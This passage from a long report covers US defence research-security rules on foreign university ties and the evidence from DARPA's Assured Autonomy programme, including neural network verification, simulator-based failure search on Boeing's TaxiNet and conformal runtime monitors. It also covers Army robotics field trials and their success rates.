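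In January 2026 the Department of War announced a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks on awards and, where practicable, automated monitoring of researchers' foreign ties. In its guidance for reviewing proposals, the department (Department of War, 2026) still defines fundamental research by the 1985 directive and calls international collaboration important. But it bars funding for joint fundamental research with anyone on any of thirteen government lists, though an assistant secretary can waive the ban in some cases.

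A Chinese engineer at a listed university may therefore read the paper about the plastic sheet but not work on the project that produced it. The department also requires steps to reduce the risk if a professor has published with someone at a listed institution in the previous five years, though it should not reject her proposal for that reason alone. Reviewers use the lists in force at the time of the review, so a paper can trigger this requirement even if the department listed the co-author's university after the paper was published.

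The department updated the Section 1286 list on 23 July 2026, naming 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, as MeriTalk reported. On 17 August the department gave 30 American universities two weeks to audit their ties to listed institutions and to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-backed language and cultural centres. The universities had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed and end problematic partnerships, or risk losing eligibility for federal research funding.

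DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* lists the institutions, including Johns Hopkins, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland, which hold the Army's best-known agreements on autonomy, are not among them. Officials did not disclose how they chose the 30.

On 19 October the department announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships, taking more than 80 "termination-related actions". The total includes precautionary terminations involving institutions that were not on the list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said the actions had dismantled 80 "propaganda cells" set up to steal intellectual property.

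The universities' own letters give a less dramatic picture. Custer (2026) reports in *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success* that The Washington Post read 17 of them and found that many universities had already planned to end the programmes or said no sensitive technology was involved. Six intended to keep at least some ties to Chinese institutions. Both accounts can be true if "mitigated" includes keeping a partnership under tighter conditions, but then the figure of 80 is a poor measure of how much technology the audits protected.

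### Security and its cost to research

Supporters of the rules argue that taxpayers should not pay for research that strengthens China's armed forces. The House Select Committee on China said in *ICYMI* (2026) that its investigation had found Chinese collaborators exploiting Pentagon-funded work. The Washington Examiner's *Dozens of American universities maintain partnerships with Chinese military-linked entities* identified three public universities that disclosed relationships with the Beijing Institute of Technology, a leading centre of Chinese defence research. None of the three was among the 30 universities the department ordered to conduct audits.

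This argument holds even when results are published, because a partner in the truck project would learn much more than a reader of the paper, including which tests failed, how to reproduce the error and what the group planned to try next. The partner would also know about the flaw months before publication, when the Army might not have repaired it. That is a good reason to screen partners on work close to a military system, but a weaker one where a group uses public data and shares its code as it goes.

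University leaders object more to how the department has enforced the rules than to protecting research. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped develop the first list, and she said most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She feared that universities would be held liable for partnerships that predated the list. The five-year rule on co-authors makes that fear reasonable, at least for individual researchers.

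The harm is wider if researchers avoid lawful collaboration because they cannot predict which institution the department will list next. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) said the "steady erosion" of research ties was harming the United States and China. Assured autonomy might lose a foreign group that would have found a flaw first, or a student who chose a different subject, and a count of terminated partnerships would not include either loss.

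There are few good measurements of the benefits and drawbacks of research security policies. Jason Day, a Defense Department official, told a 2025 workshop that understanding their effects was urgent, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). The department's inspector general evaluated its protections for academic research the same year, but the full report is classified.

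## Proofs, simulations and monitors from DARPA's programme

DARPA planned to release the tools from its Assured Autonomy programme for both commercial and military use, so outsiders can inspect much of the work. The agency announced the programme on 16 August 2017. Comparing a machine's accident rate with that of human drivers was then attracting attention as a simple test of safety, particularly for self-driving cars. DARPA (2017) objected that this could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gave very little confidence about rare disasters.

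Sandeep Neema, who ran the programme, wanted researchers to pursue continual assurance by stating a system's safety goals explicitly and gathering evidence, before and during its use, that it met them.

### Teams and test vehicles

Three organisations led the evaluations, and research groups fitted their methods to the test vehicles.

| Setting | Vehicle and task | Evaluation team | Research groups |
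|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Small aircraft taxiing on an airfield | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT |
| Land | Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, avoiding obstacles | Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories |
| Undersea | Robot inspecting equipment on the seabed without a map | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania |

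DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the first 18 months. Boeing's aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it, and it stopped when something obscured its camera. The Army's vehicle used learned software to separate the ground from obstacles in its laser data. The undersea robot used much less time and energy than before to finish its inspection. DARPA did not report the number of trials or failures, so these demonstrations show that the methods can work but not how often they do.

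HRL Laboratories combined computer-checked safety proofs about a mathematical model of the learned software with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from that model. The combination is sensible because a proof about a model offers little assurance once the vehicle stops behaving like the model.

Other groups worked on more general tools. The software company Galois worked with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin to develop provably correct training, automated tests and runtime monitors, according to Galois' *Assured Learning*. SRI built tools to make AI resistant to attack and its decisions easier to interpret, according to its *DARPA Assured Autonomy*.

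Neema said in 2020 that the technologies needed more work before anyone could deploy them. The second phase would extend them to larger systems and more hazards, and make them handle changes in the environment better. In May 2022 the Pentagon's test office described the programme as a current DARPA project led by William Martin. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal still collects the programme's software and publications, but DARPA does not appear to have published a final evaluation, so the researchers' own papers are the best evidence of what the programme achieved.

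### The reachable set

Verification of a moving machine has to cover its physics as well as its network. Let x(t) be the machine's state at time t, such as its position, speed and heading. A network N reads the state at regular moments tₖ and holds its command u until the next reading:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where u(t) = N(x(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁.

The function f describes how the machine moves. A simulation starts from one state and follows one path. A verification tool starts from a whole set of states X₀ and tries to follow all the paths at once. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the machine could be in at time t after starting somewhere in X₀. If U is the set of unsafe states, the machine is safe until time T when

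R(t) ∩ U = ∅ for every t from 0 to T.

Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation to find, so most tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain R(t). If this larger set avoids U, the machine is safe. If it overlaps U, the machine may be unsafe, or the overlap may contain only states the machine can never reach.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it computes

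y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The expression 2x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 3]. Replacing its negative values with zero leaves y in [0, 3], which is exact.

Now suppose y is the speed the network commands, 2x₁ is the speed of the vehicle in front, and the safety rule is y − 2x₁ ≤ 2. A tool that stores only the separate ranges of y and 2x₁ subtracts [0, 2] from [0, 3] and gets [−2, 3]. It cannot prove the rule because the upper bound, 3, is greater than 2.

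The rule does hold. When 2x₁ − x₂ is positive, y − 2x₁ equals −x₂, which lies in [−1, 1]. Otherwise y is zero and 2x₁ is at most x₂, so y − 2x₁ lies in [−1, 0]. The true range is therefore [−1, 1]. The expression could reach the tool's upper limit of 3 only if x₁ were 1 in the formula for y and 0 in the term 2x₁.

One remedy is to divide the inputs into smaller sets and check each separately. If the tool cuts the range of x₁ into pieces of width h, its upper limit for y − 2x₁ becomes 1 + 2h. Two pieces lower the limit from 3 to 2, which proves the rule, and four lower it to 1.5.

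Another is to keep y tied to its inputs by straight lines. For z = 2x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 3, the neuron's output always satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ ¾(z + 1).

Without dividing anything, the tool can use these inequalities to show that y − 2x₁ lies in [−1, 1.5]. This range is much tighter than the first attempt, but it is still too wide to prove a rule with a limit of 1.2, even though the neuron would satisfy it.

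### Why scale is hard

Dividing each input into pieces works well with two inputs but badly with many. With four pieces per input, five inputs produce 1,024 cases and ten produce more than a million. A camera image contains far too many numbers for this method to work.

Dividing by neuron has a similar problem. Each neuron of this kind either outputs zero or passes its input on, and it is simple to analyse once a tool has determined which. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Many never occur for a given set of inputs, and good tools discard large groups of them at once. But the problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so no known method is fast in every case.

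In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested Vanderbilt's verification tool of the same name on 45 versions of a small network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, and measured the trade-off between speed and precision. Exact methods showed that 42 of the networks satisfied one of the safety properties and three did not.

| Method | Safe networks proved safe | Total time |
|---|---|---|
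| Zonotopes (simple symmetric shapes) | 2 of 42 | 3 seconds |
| Abstract domain (looser estimates of each range) | 19 of 42 | 72 seconds |
| Approximate star sets (variables stay linked) | 29 of 42 | 52 seconds |
| Exact star sets | 42 of 42 | 1,371 seconds |

Zonotopes alone would have failed to verify 40 safe networks. Star sets do better because they record how quantities depend on one another, as the straight lines do in the example. The exact star-set method took 26 times as long as the approximate one, on networks with only five inputs and 300 neurons.

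In a control loop, any overestimate of the range of possible states at one step carries into the next. Suppose a vehicle is xₖ metres from the centreline and its controller halves the distance at each step, so that xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ with uₖ = −xₖ/2. If it starts within a metre of the line, it is within a millimetre after ten steps. A tool that treats xₖ and uₖ as independent adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Its range grows by half at every step, reaching almost 58 metres on either side after ten. Real tools track more of the dependence between xₖ and uₖ, but the same kind of growth can still make their results too imprecise to be useful.

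### The state of verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their tools at two annual competitions, one for networks alone and one for networks in control loops. Eight teams entered the 2025 competition for networks alone. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still described verifying neural networks as an open problem.

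The tools are now good at the competition's tasks. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as the collision-avoidance networks.

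The 94 per cent is a poor guide to how much of a vehicle's software the tools could verify. Nearly a third of the tasks came from one set of text-classification problems with very small networks. The tasks for large networks usually concern tiny changes to one image. In a benchmark for indoor robots, for example, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. But several image benchmarks excluded tasks that a basic method could solve, which made the competition harder.

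Correct labels are much harder to guarantee when the changes to an image are larger. One network in the competition's materials labelled 84 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could guarantee a correct label for only 66 per cent when every pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. A similar network labelled about 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could guarantee about 35 per cent for changes of up to 8 levels. A cloud passing over a runway changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels.

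Verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect or incomplete answer from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. A wrong counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but a wrong proof may go unnoticed. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

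Over two months, an AI coding agent wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner. The result suggests that the need for specialist programmers, which held back program verification in the 1980s, may become less of an obstacle. It does not show that a novice could do the same, because Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University included Stanley Bak, who had built an earlier verifier and helped to run the competition.

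The competition for control loops is closer to what a vehicle needs. Four tools took part in 2026, using the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, settled 21 of its 23 tasks, proving safe or successful behaviour in 14 and finding violations in seven. It took 33 seconds to prove that a simulated quadrotor would reach its target height and stay there from every starting state in a specified range.

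Some of these results are narrower than they look. CORA could verify a cart balancing a pole only after its developers shrank each side of the four-dimensional set of starting states to 40 per cent of its original length, leaving less than 3 per cent of the volume.

CORA's analysis of a spacecraft-docking task was also inconclusive. The spacecraft seemed stable in simulation, but Sasaki and colleagues write that the computed reachable set "explodes over time". The controller may be safe, but neither the simulations nor CORA's analysis is enough to establish that.

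Training can make a neural network easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's state. Designers who want a proof may therefore gain more from changing the network than from waiting for a faster verifier.

All of these controllers receive quantities such as speed and angle directly rather than through a camera, and most have no more than a few hundred neurons. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale, and the limited range of properties that engineers can express, as continuing problems for neural network verification.

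### Searching a flight simulator for failures

The Berkeley and Boeing teams took a different approach to a network that does use a camera. The network is part of TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system for steering an aircraft along a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer.

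In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tried to make the system fail. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the tests started the aircraft off the line, so the Berkeley team gave it ten seconds to get within that distance and required it to stay there until the 30-second test ended.

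The team scored each test by how comfortably the aircraft met the requirement. If d(t) is its distance from the centreline, the score for the original rule is

ρ = 1.5 − max d(t), taken over the whole test.

The score is 0.5 when the largest deviation is 1 metre and −2.5 when it is 4 metres. For the relaxed rule, only the last 20 seconds count. A score is more useful than a pass or fail because a search program can use it to identify which changes bring the aircraft closer to failure.

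The team described the possible tests in Scenic, a language for writing scenes with random elements. The tests could vary the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Software called VerifAI chose values for these, ran each test in the X-Plane flight simulator and recorded the score.

The aircraft met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random tests, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

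The team then looked for causes. The aircraft did badly in the dim early morning and where another runway crossed its own and interrupted the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

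They also repeated the failed tests using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, which showed that the steering controller could handle those cases and that the network's estimates had caused the failures.

To retrain the network, the team made new sets of images of the same size as Boeing's.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
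|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more scenes from the weakest places | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still usually strayed several metres from the line at the runway crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding more pictures of the crossing to an existing training set was worse still, cutting the pass rate from 82 to 73 per cent, which shows that training a network on more examples of a failure may not fix it.

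VerifAI can also concentrate its search on failures. It runs a batch of tests, raises the probability of sampling the conditions that produced the worst scores, and repeats. After about 1,200 tests of one retrained network, it assigned 79 per cent of the sampling probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, near the crossing. The researchers already knew about that weakness, so finding it was a good check on the method.

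Fremont and colleagues acknowledged that a failure rate of 14 per cent was far too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never meant to deploy TaxiNet. The percentages also depend on their choice of tests, which treated every daylight hour as equally likely and started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line and 30 degrees off course. A real pilot would seldom line up so badly, so the failure rate in service might be lower, but it might be higher at an airport with worn markings that the simulator did not reproduce.

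The study is strong evidence that searching a simulator can find realistic faults and their causes. It shows less clearly what DARPA's money achieved, because the National Science Foundation, Toyota and another DARPA programme also supported the work.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can warn the vehicle when the camera shows something unlike the training data. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes a set of engineering tools the university built to provide such monitors and to support training, testing, verification and building assurance cases. The monitors mostly use conformal prediction, a statistical method.

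Engineers first choose a score for how unusual an image is. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses two kinds of network to compute such scores. A variational autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The other network, a form of support vector data description, learns to map familiar images close to a central point, so a large distance from that point suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

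The engineers then compute the scores of n ordinary images that they kept out of training. For a new image with score s, the monitor calculates

p = (1 + the number of those n images that score s or more) / (n + 1).

Suppose n is 999 and four of the images score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and an alarm set to sound when p is 0.01 or less will sound. When the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, whatever scoring method the engineers chose.

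A false alarm rate of one per cent is still high for a camera that takes thirty pictures a second, because it allows a false alarm about every three seconds. A practical monitor therefore has to combine evidence from many pictures, but successive pictures are too alike to count as independent. In simulations, Cai and Koutsoukos found that their monitor raised very few false alarms and had short delays. It took about as long to run as the network it was checking.

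The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, so a poor scoring method might still give an icy runway an ordinary score. Some unfamiliar images, such as an oddly shaped cloud, are also harmless, and an aircraft that stopped for all of them would be safe but not very useful.

Vanderbilt also used conformal prediction to check a network's answers. The monitor calculates p for each possible label and keeps the labels that are not too unusual. The vehicle can act if one label remains, but if several remain, the picture is too ambiguous. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) used this approach in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* to keep the error rate below a chosen limit while reducing the number of ambiguous cases. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) describe a later version in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using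 Inductive Conformal Prediction*. It compresses the images so that similar ones end up close together, which makes the method fast enough for real-time use. The limit on errors also assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set it.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can then do something safer. The groups working with Boeing developed an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which chose a response such as stopping the aircraft or going around an obstacle. Galois wrote its monitors in Copilot, a language it created with NASA, and planned for them to trigger recovery automatically.

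The trusted controller must take over while it can still prevent an accident. S is the set of states from which it can keep the aircraft on the runway. At regular intervals, the monitor computes every state the aircraft could reach before the next check, whatever the network commands. If all of them lie in S, the network can keep control until that check. If any lies outside, the trusted controller takes over at once, while the aircraft is still in S.

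An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and up to 30 degrees off course drifts sideways at up to 2.5 metres per second. If the monitor checks every half second, the aircraft could drift 1.25 metres before the next check. If the trusted controller then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft rolls another 6.25 metres and drifts up to 3.1 metres further. The monitor must therefore hand over control when the aircraft is about 4.4 metres from the edge.

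The safety argument now depends on a sensor that measures the distance to the edge, just as the forest drone's depended on its rangefinder. TaxiNet's own estimate of that distance would be a bad source, since the monitor would be wrong whenever the network was. A satellite receiver or a second sensor would be better, though an enemy can jam satellite signals.

### An assurance case for the taxiing aircraft

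Proofs, simulations and monitors support different parts of an assurance case. For an aircraft like Boeing's, the top claim might be that it stays on the runway when taxiing in daylight at a particular airport.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps the aircraft near the line if the position estimates are accurate enough | Reachability proof | The equations may not match the aircraft |
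| The network's estimates are accurate enough in expected conditions | Search in a simulator | Real scenes may differ from simulated ones |
| The monitor detects inputs outside those conditions | Calibration and tests on unfamiliar images | It may miss a dangerous image |
| The trusted controller can always stop in time | Reachability proof and braking tests | It may receive the wrong position |

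The claims depend on one another. For example, the proof about the controller might assume that the estimates are never wrong by more than half a metre, which the simulations then have to test. If the simulations show an error of 2 metres, the proof is still valid but no longer supports the top claim. Galois planned to reassess the level of assurance whenever the system broke a design assumption, which would reveal such gaps while the vehicle was in service.

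The failure rates of the retrained aircraft and the monitor can be multiplied only if the monitor's rate holds for the retrained aircraft's particular failures. If the aircraft leaves the runway in 0.5 per cent of tests and the monitor catches nine in ten of those failures, the combined rate is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. There is good reason to doubt that the monitor would catch that many. The best retrained network had seen many extra pictures of the runway crossing, but it still strayed several metres there. A monitor that used the same pictures as examples of normal conditions would probably treat the crossing as familiar and raise no alarm.

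### What a proof leaves open

A proof cannot show that engineers chose the right specification, as with the search drone that skipped narrow tracks. An aircraft could obey Boeing's 1.5-metre rule and still hit a parked lorry, so Boeing handled obstacles separately. Engineers can also specify only what the available language can express. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a rule comparing the outputs of two networks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

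The model of the world may be wrong too. Tran and colleagues tested a small network that controls a car's speed and must keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. They proved the system safe for five seconds when the car in front started at 27 to 30 metres per second, using equations that left out friction. When they added a small friction term, they found breaches of the required gap, though not necessarily collisions, at every speed they tried. At 30 metres per second, the new term changes a car's acceleration by about 0.045 metres per second squared, less than a hundredth of the braking in the test.

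The researchers found this surprising and suggested that the network did badly because its training had also left out friction. The original proof was correct, but only for a model of the car without friction. Engineers can reduce the problem by proving safety for a range of friction values, but this enlarges the reachable set, so they will be unable to prove the safety of more systems that are in fact safe.

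Perception is the hardest of these gaps because nobody has equations for everything a camera might see. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks avoids this problem for a taxiing aircraft by putting an image generator in front of the controller. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would take. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it would not apply on a sunny afternoon if the generator never included the aircraft's own shadow.

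Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A network that has been proved safe might therefore break the specification when it runs, if its output is close to the limit. In 2026 the competition's organisers stopped letting tools use numerical tolerance to overturn another tool's proof, but they acknowledged that this did not fully solve the problem.

### Neuro-symbolic learning and later programmes

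DARPA followed Assured Autonomy with Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) and invited proposals for it in 2022. Neema managed the programme at first, Executive Gov reported. DARPA asked for algorithms that "deeply integrate symbolic reasoning with data-driven machine learning" in the funding call, and excluded research that would mainly produce gradual improvements.

In such a system, a neural network might recognise a lorry, a bridge and a river in a picture. The system could then apply a separate set of rules to infer that the lorry can cross the river only at the bridge, and to reject a report that it is driving on the water. Engineers can read the rules and check them with established methods, but the network's perception remains difficult to verify. If it mistakes a barge for a lorry, valid reasoning from the rules may still lead to a wrong conclusion.

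Eight organisations agreed to develop the algorithms, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*. Four of them, SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Rockwell Collins, would also develop methods for gathering evidence of correctness and measuring mission risks. All four had taken part in Assured Autonomy, Rockwell Collins under the name Collins Aerospace. SRI puts its share of the funding at $5.4 million. The new programme therefore let some established groups keep working on assurance, but moved them towards a technical approach that DARPA had chosen in advance.

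DARPA planned three phases, starting in computer games and ending with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system would carry out a reconnaissance mission. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was to test the results. ANSR has also funded work in the wider field. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge its support in their account of the 2026 competition, along with support from the Air Force, the National Science Foundation and Germany's research foundation.

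Alvaro Velasquez, a later manager of ANSR, described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". That definition brings ANSR closer to alignment research than most work on assured autonomy. Researchers can prove that a reconnaissance aircraft obeys written rules, such as staying out of closed airspace, but they need other evidence that it will choose sensibly in situations the rules don't cover.

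DARPA's later programmes also go beyond proofs about individual networks. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees about when an AI system will or will not have a particular capability. SABER is developing teams that attack AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses. Such attacks can reveal faults in a complete system that no verifier could analyse, though Roger Schell's old objection to relying on them still applies.

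## Army field trials and experiments with soldiers

Some faults appear only when engineers put all the parts on one robot and test it outdoors. The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) has tested research software this way for more than twenty years. The best-documented trials of university work come from the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a partnership between ARL, companies and universities that ran from 2010 to 2019.

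### The robotics alliance

The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) announced $63.2 million for the first five years and a possible $66.5 million for the next five (*Army leverages private industry, academia to advance robotics research*, 2010). General Dynamics Robotic Systems led the consortium. The other founding members were Boston Dynamics, QinetiQ North America, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon, Florida A&M, the University of Central Florida and the University of Pennsylvania. By 2014 the members included MIT and Florida State University, and by 2019 Boston Dynamics was no longer listed.

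ARL said the Army "drives the research direction". Jon Bornstein, the alliance's first manager, wanted robots that soldiers would trust and work with as they do military dogs.

*Robotic collaborative technology alliance* (Dean and DiBerardino, 2014) describes how General Dynamics combined software from more than a dozen organisations. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote code that had to respond within strict time limits, while university groups preferred looser research tools. Export controls also constrained the work. Making everyone adopt one system would have used up research money, so General Dynamics wrote a program that translated messages between the systems. It also supplied a shared store for all the robot's information about its surroundings, a simulator free of export restrictions, and a standard small robot.

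Researchers could run about ten times as many tests in the simulator as on a real robot. The simulator included a detailed model of the Pennsylvania training site where ARL held its main trials. The model helped them find bugs early, but they could also use it to tune their software to the site's buildings before the trials. Success at that site is therefore weaker evidence of how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar village.

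Quang, Childers and colleagues (2022), in *Robotics CTA*, review the alliance's collaboration tools, management and experiments to help later projects with "disparate and distant teams". The trial records also show that parts that work separately can interfere with one another on a shared robot. On one robot, the arm blocked the cameras' view of the object it was supposed to pick up. On another, running all the vision software together cut the update rate from more than ten a second to about two, and the robot's estimate of its position became less accurate.

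### Watching the back door

ARL held the alliance's mid-term trials, called the capstone experiment, in October 2014 at Fort Indiantown Gap, a training site with nine full-scale buildings and paved streets. *US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance 2014 Capstone Experiment* (Childers, Lennon and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest account.

In the main experiment, a small wheeled robot had to find a building, face one of its doors and watch for people coming out. A typical command was "screen the back of the building behind the car". The robot carried it out in five steps:

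1. It labelled each part of its camera image as building, car, grass and so on, and used a laser scanner to place the labelled objects on a map.
2. It matched the words of the command to objects on the map, a step called symbol grounding. If the command mentioned something out of sight, the robot guessed where it was.
3. It planned a path and revised it as more of the scene came into view.
4. At its destination, it looked for doors on the walls of the building and turned towards one.
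5. It detected and tracked anyone who came out.

ARL had time for 17 complete runs. An observer scored each from 0 to 100 in steps of 20.

| Mission | Runs | Fully successful | Mean score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the front of a bar to the back | 6 | 4 | 87 | Slow network; communications failure |
| From near the bar to a church | 4 | 3 | 80 | Robot chose the wrong building |
| Along one side of the church | 4 | 2 | 75 | Software crash and restart |
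| From a petrol station to the back of the bar | 3 | 2 | 93 | Battery failure |

Of the 17 runs, 11 (65 per cent) received full marks. The person being watched always left by the door the robot was facing, so the test could not measure how often the robot would miss someone leaving by another door.

The Army report gives conflicting accounts of the first run. A table lists a collision with the building, but according to the text, staff stopped the robot because it was about to collide. The researchers blamed a slow network, which had delayed updates to the robot's map. They reduced the video quality for later runs, and the problem did not come back.

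Accounts also differ on why the robot headed for the wrong building in the seventh run. Childers and colleagues attribute none of the failures to navigation by landmarks. *Integrated Intelligence for Human-Robot Teams*, by Oh, Howard and colleagues, attributes one failure to symbol grounding, evidently this one. Three ARL scientists co-wrote both accounts. Symbol grounding is the more convincing explanation, since a robot that matches a command to the wrong object would choose the wrong building. After that run, staff moved the starting point closer to the church, and the remaining three runs of that mission succeeded.

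Oh and colleagues also report a significant improvement since December 2013, when the average score in 20 similar runs was 50 and only 30 per cent earned full marks. Easier conditions may explain some of the improvement. The 2013 trials took place in snow and ice, and for the 2014 runs ARL chose tasks that earlier tests had shown the robot could do. In separate tests in a cluttered car park, the robot did badly when it faced a large building surrounded by objects it had not been trained to recognise.

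Some commands were also hard for people to interpret. When the researchers told 20 people to go to a barrel "in the back of the building", four interpreted the command differently from what the speaker meant. A robot could follow a reasonable reading of an order and still end up in the wrong place. In the missions that began at the petrol station, two buildings fitted the command, so an operator picked the right one on a tablet.

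### Deciding which failures count

The October trials also tested more specialised skills. One robot had to find and lift a petrol can indoors while ARL varied the can's position, the direction of its spout and the obstacles around it. The robot succeeded fully in 15 of 25 runs and partly in seven. A six-legged robot climbed 33 flights of stairs and failed to detect the stairs only once, though an operator first had to drive it to within about half a metre of the bottom step.

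A four-legged robot called Canid jumped from a box to a concrete ledge in seven of 14 attempts. Childers and colleagues excluded two failures that they attributed to bad placement on the box, two caused by faulty electronics and one caused by a broken bearing, which raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent. The exclusions were reasonable because the researchers wanted to know whether the height of the ledge mattered, but a soldier who needed the robot to make the jump would care more about the 50 per cent. Canid also failed in all four attempts to cross a ditch with loose soil and grass.

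The door-watching success rate likewise rises, from 65 to 92 per cent, if the five runs spoiled by software, battery, network or communications problems are left out. It is fairer to judge the university groups' algorithms by the higher rate and the robot by the lower one.

### The 2019 capstone and later events

The alliance ended with an event in Pittsburgh in October 2019. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances robotics research* (2019) lists what the partners demonstrated, including fast driving over rough ground and conversation between people and robots, but gives no success rates.

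A field test designed for the capstone produced better data. *Using perception cues for context-aware navigation in dynamic outdoor environments* (Wigness, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, in which a robot drove 50 to 100 metres through a mock village. It normally kept near the edge of the road. When people approached, it had to give them room, and when it detected a rifle, it had to move along the walls of buildings, where it would be harder to see.

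The robot reached its goal and switched behaviour as intended in 11 of 12 trials. In one trial it mistook something else for a rifle and took cover too early, even though the software required three detections in a row. The mistake only sent the robot towards a wall, but a similar one could endanger a bystander if the system reported threats to armed soldiers. The robot first detected real rifles at distances between half a metre and 9.9 metres, which is far too close to be much use against someone intending to shoot.

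The test was also limited because events always came in the same order: an empty street, pedestrians, then the rifle. The researchers did not measure how long the robot took to change its behaviour, though they judged the change prompt. They also noticed that the robot often stopped when someone approached quickly. They saw this as a possible safety feature, but planned to relax it so that the robot would keep up its pace. Doing so would have improved the robot's score on SARA's later measure of speed.

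Stuart Young, the alliance's manager in 2019, told The Robot Report that AI systems were still "brittle" and that the Army needed more confidence in its robots than Netflix needs in a film recommendation. He said self-driving car companies relied on detailed maps, which the Army could not expect to have in a war or after a disaster. He thought the Army therefore had to pay for its own research, even though private companies would outspend it ten to one. He also expected the Army's next efforts to cover about 100 problems that interested its vehicle developers "instead of 10,000". SARA, with its single topic per cycle, began the following year.

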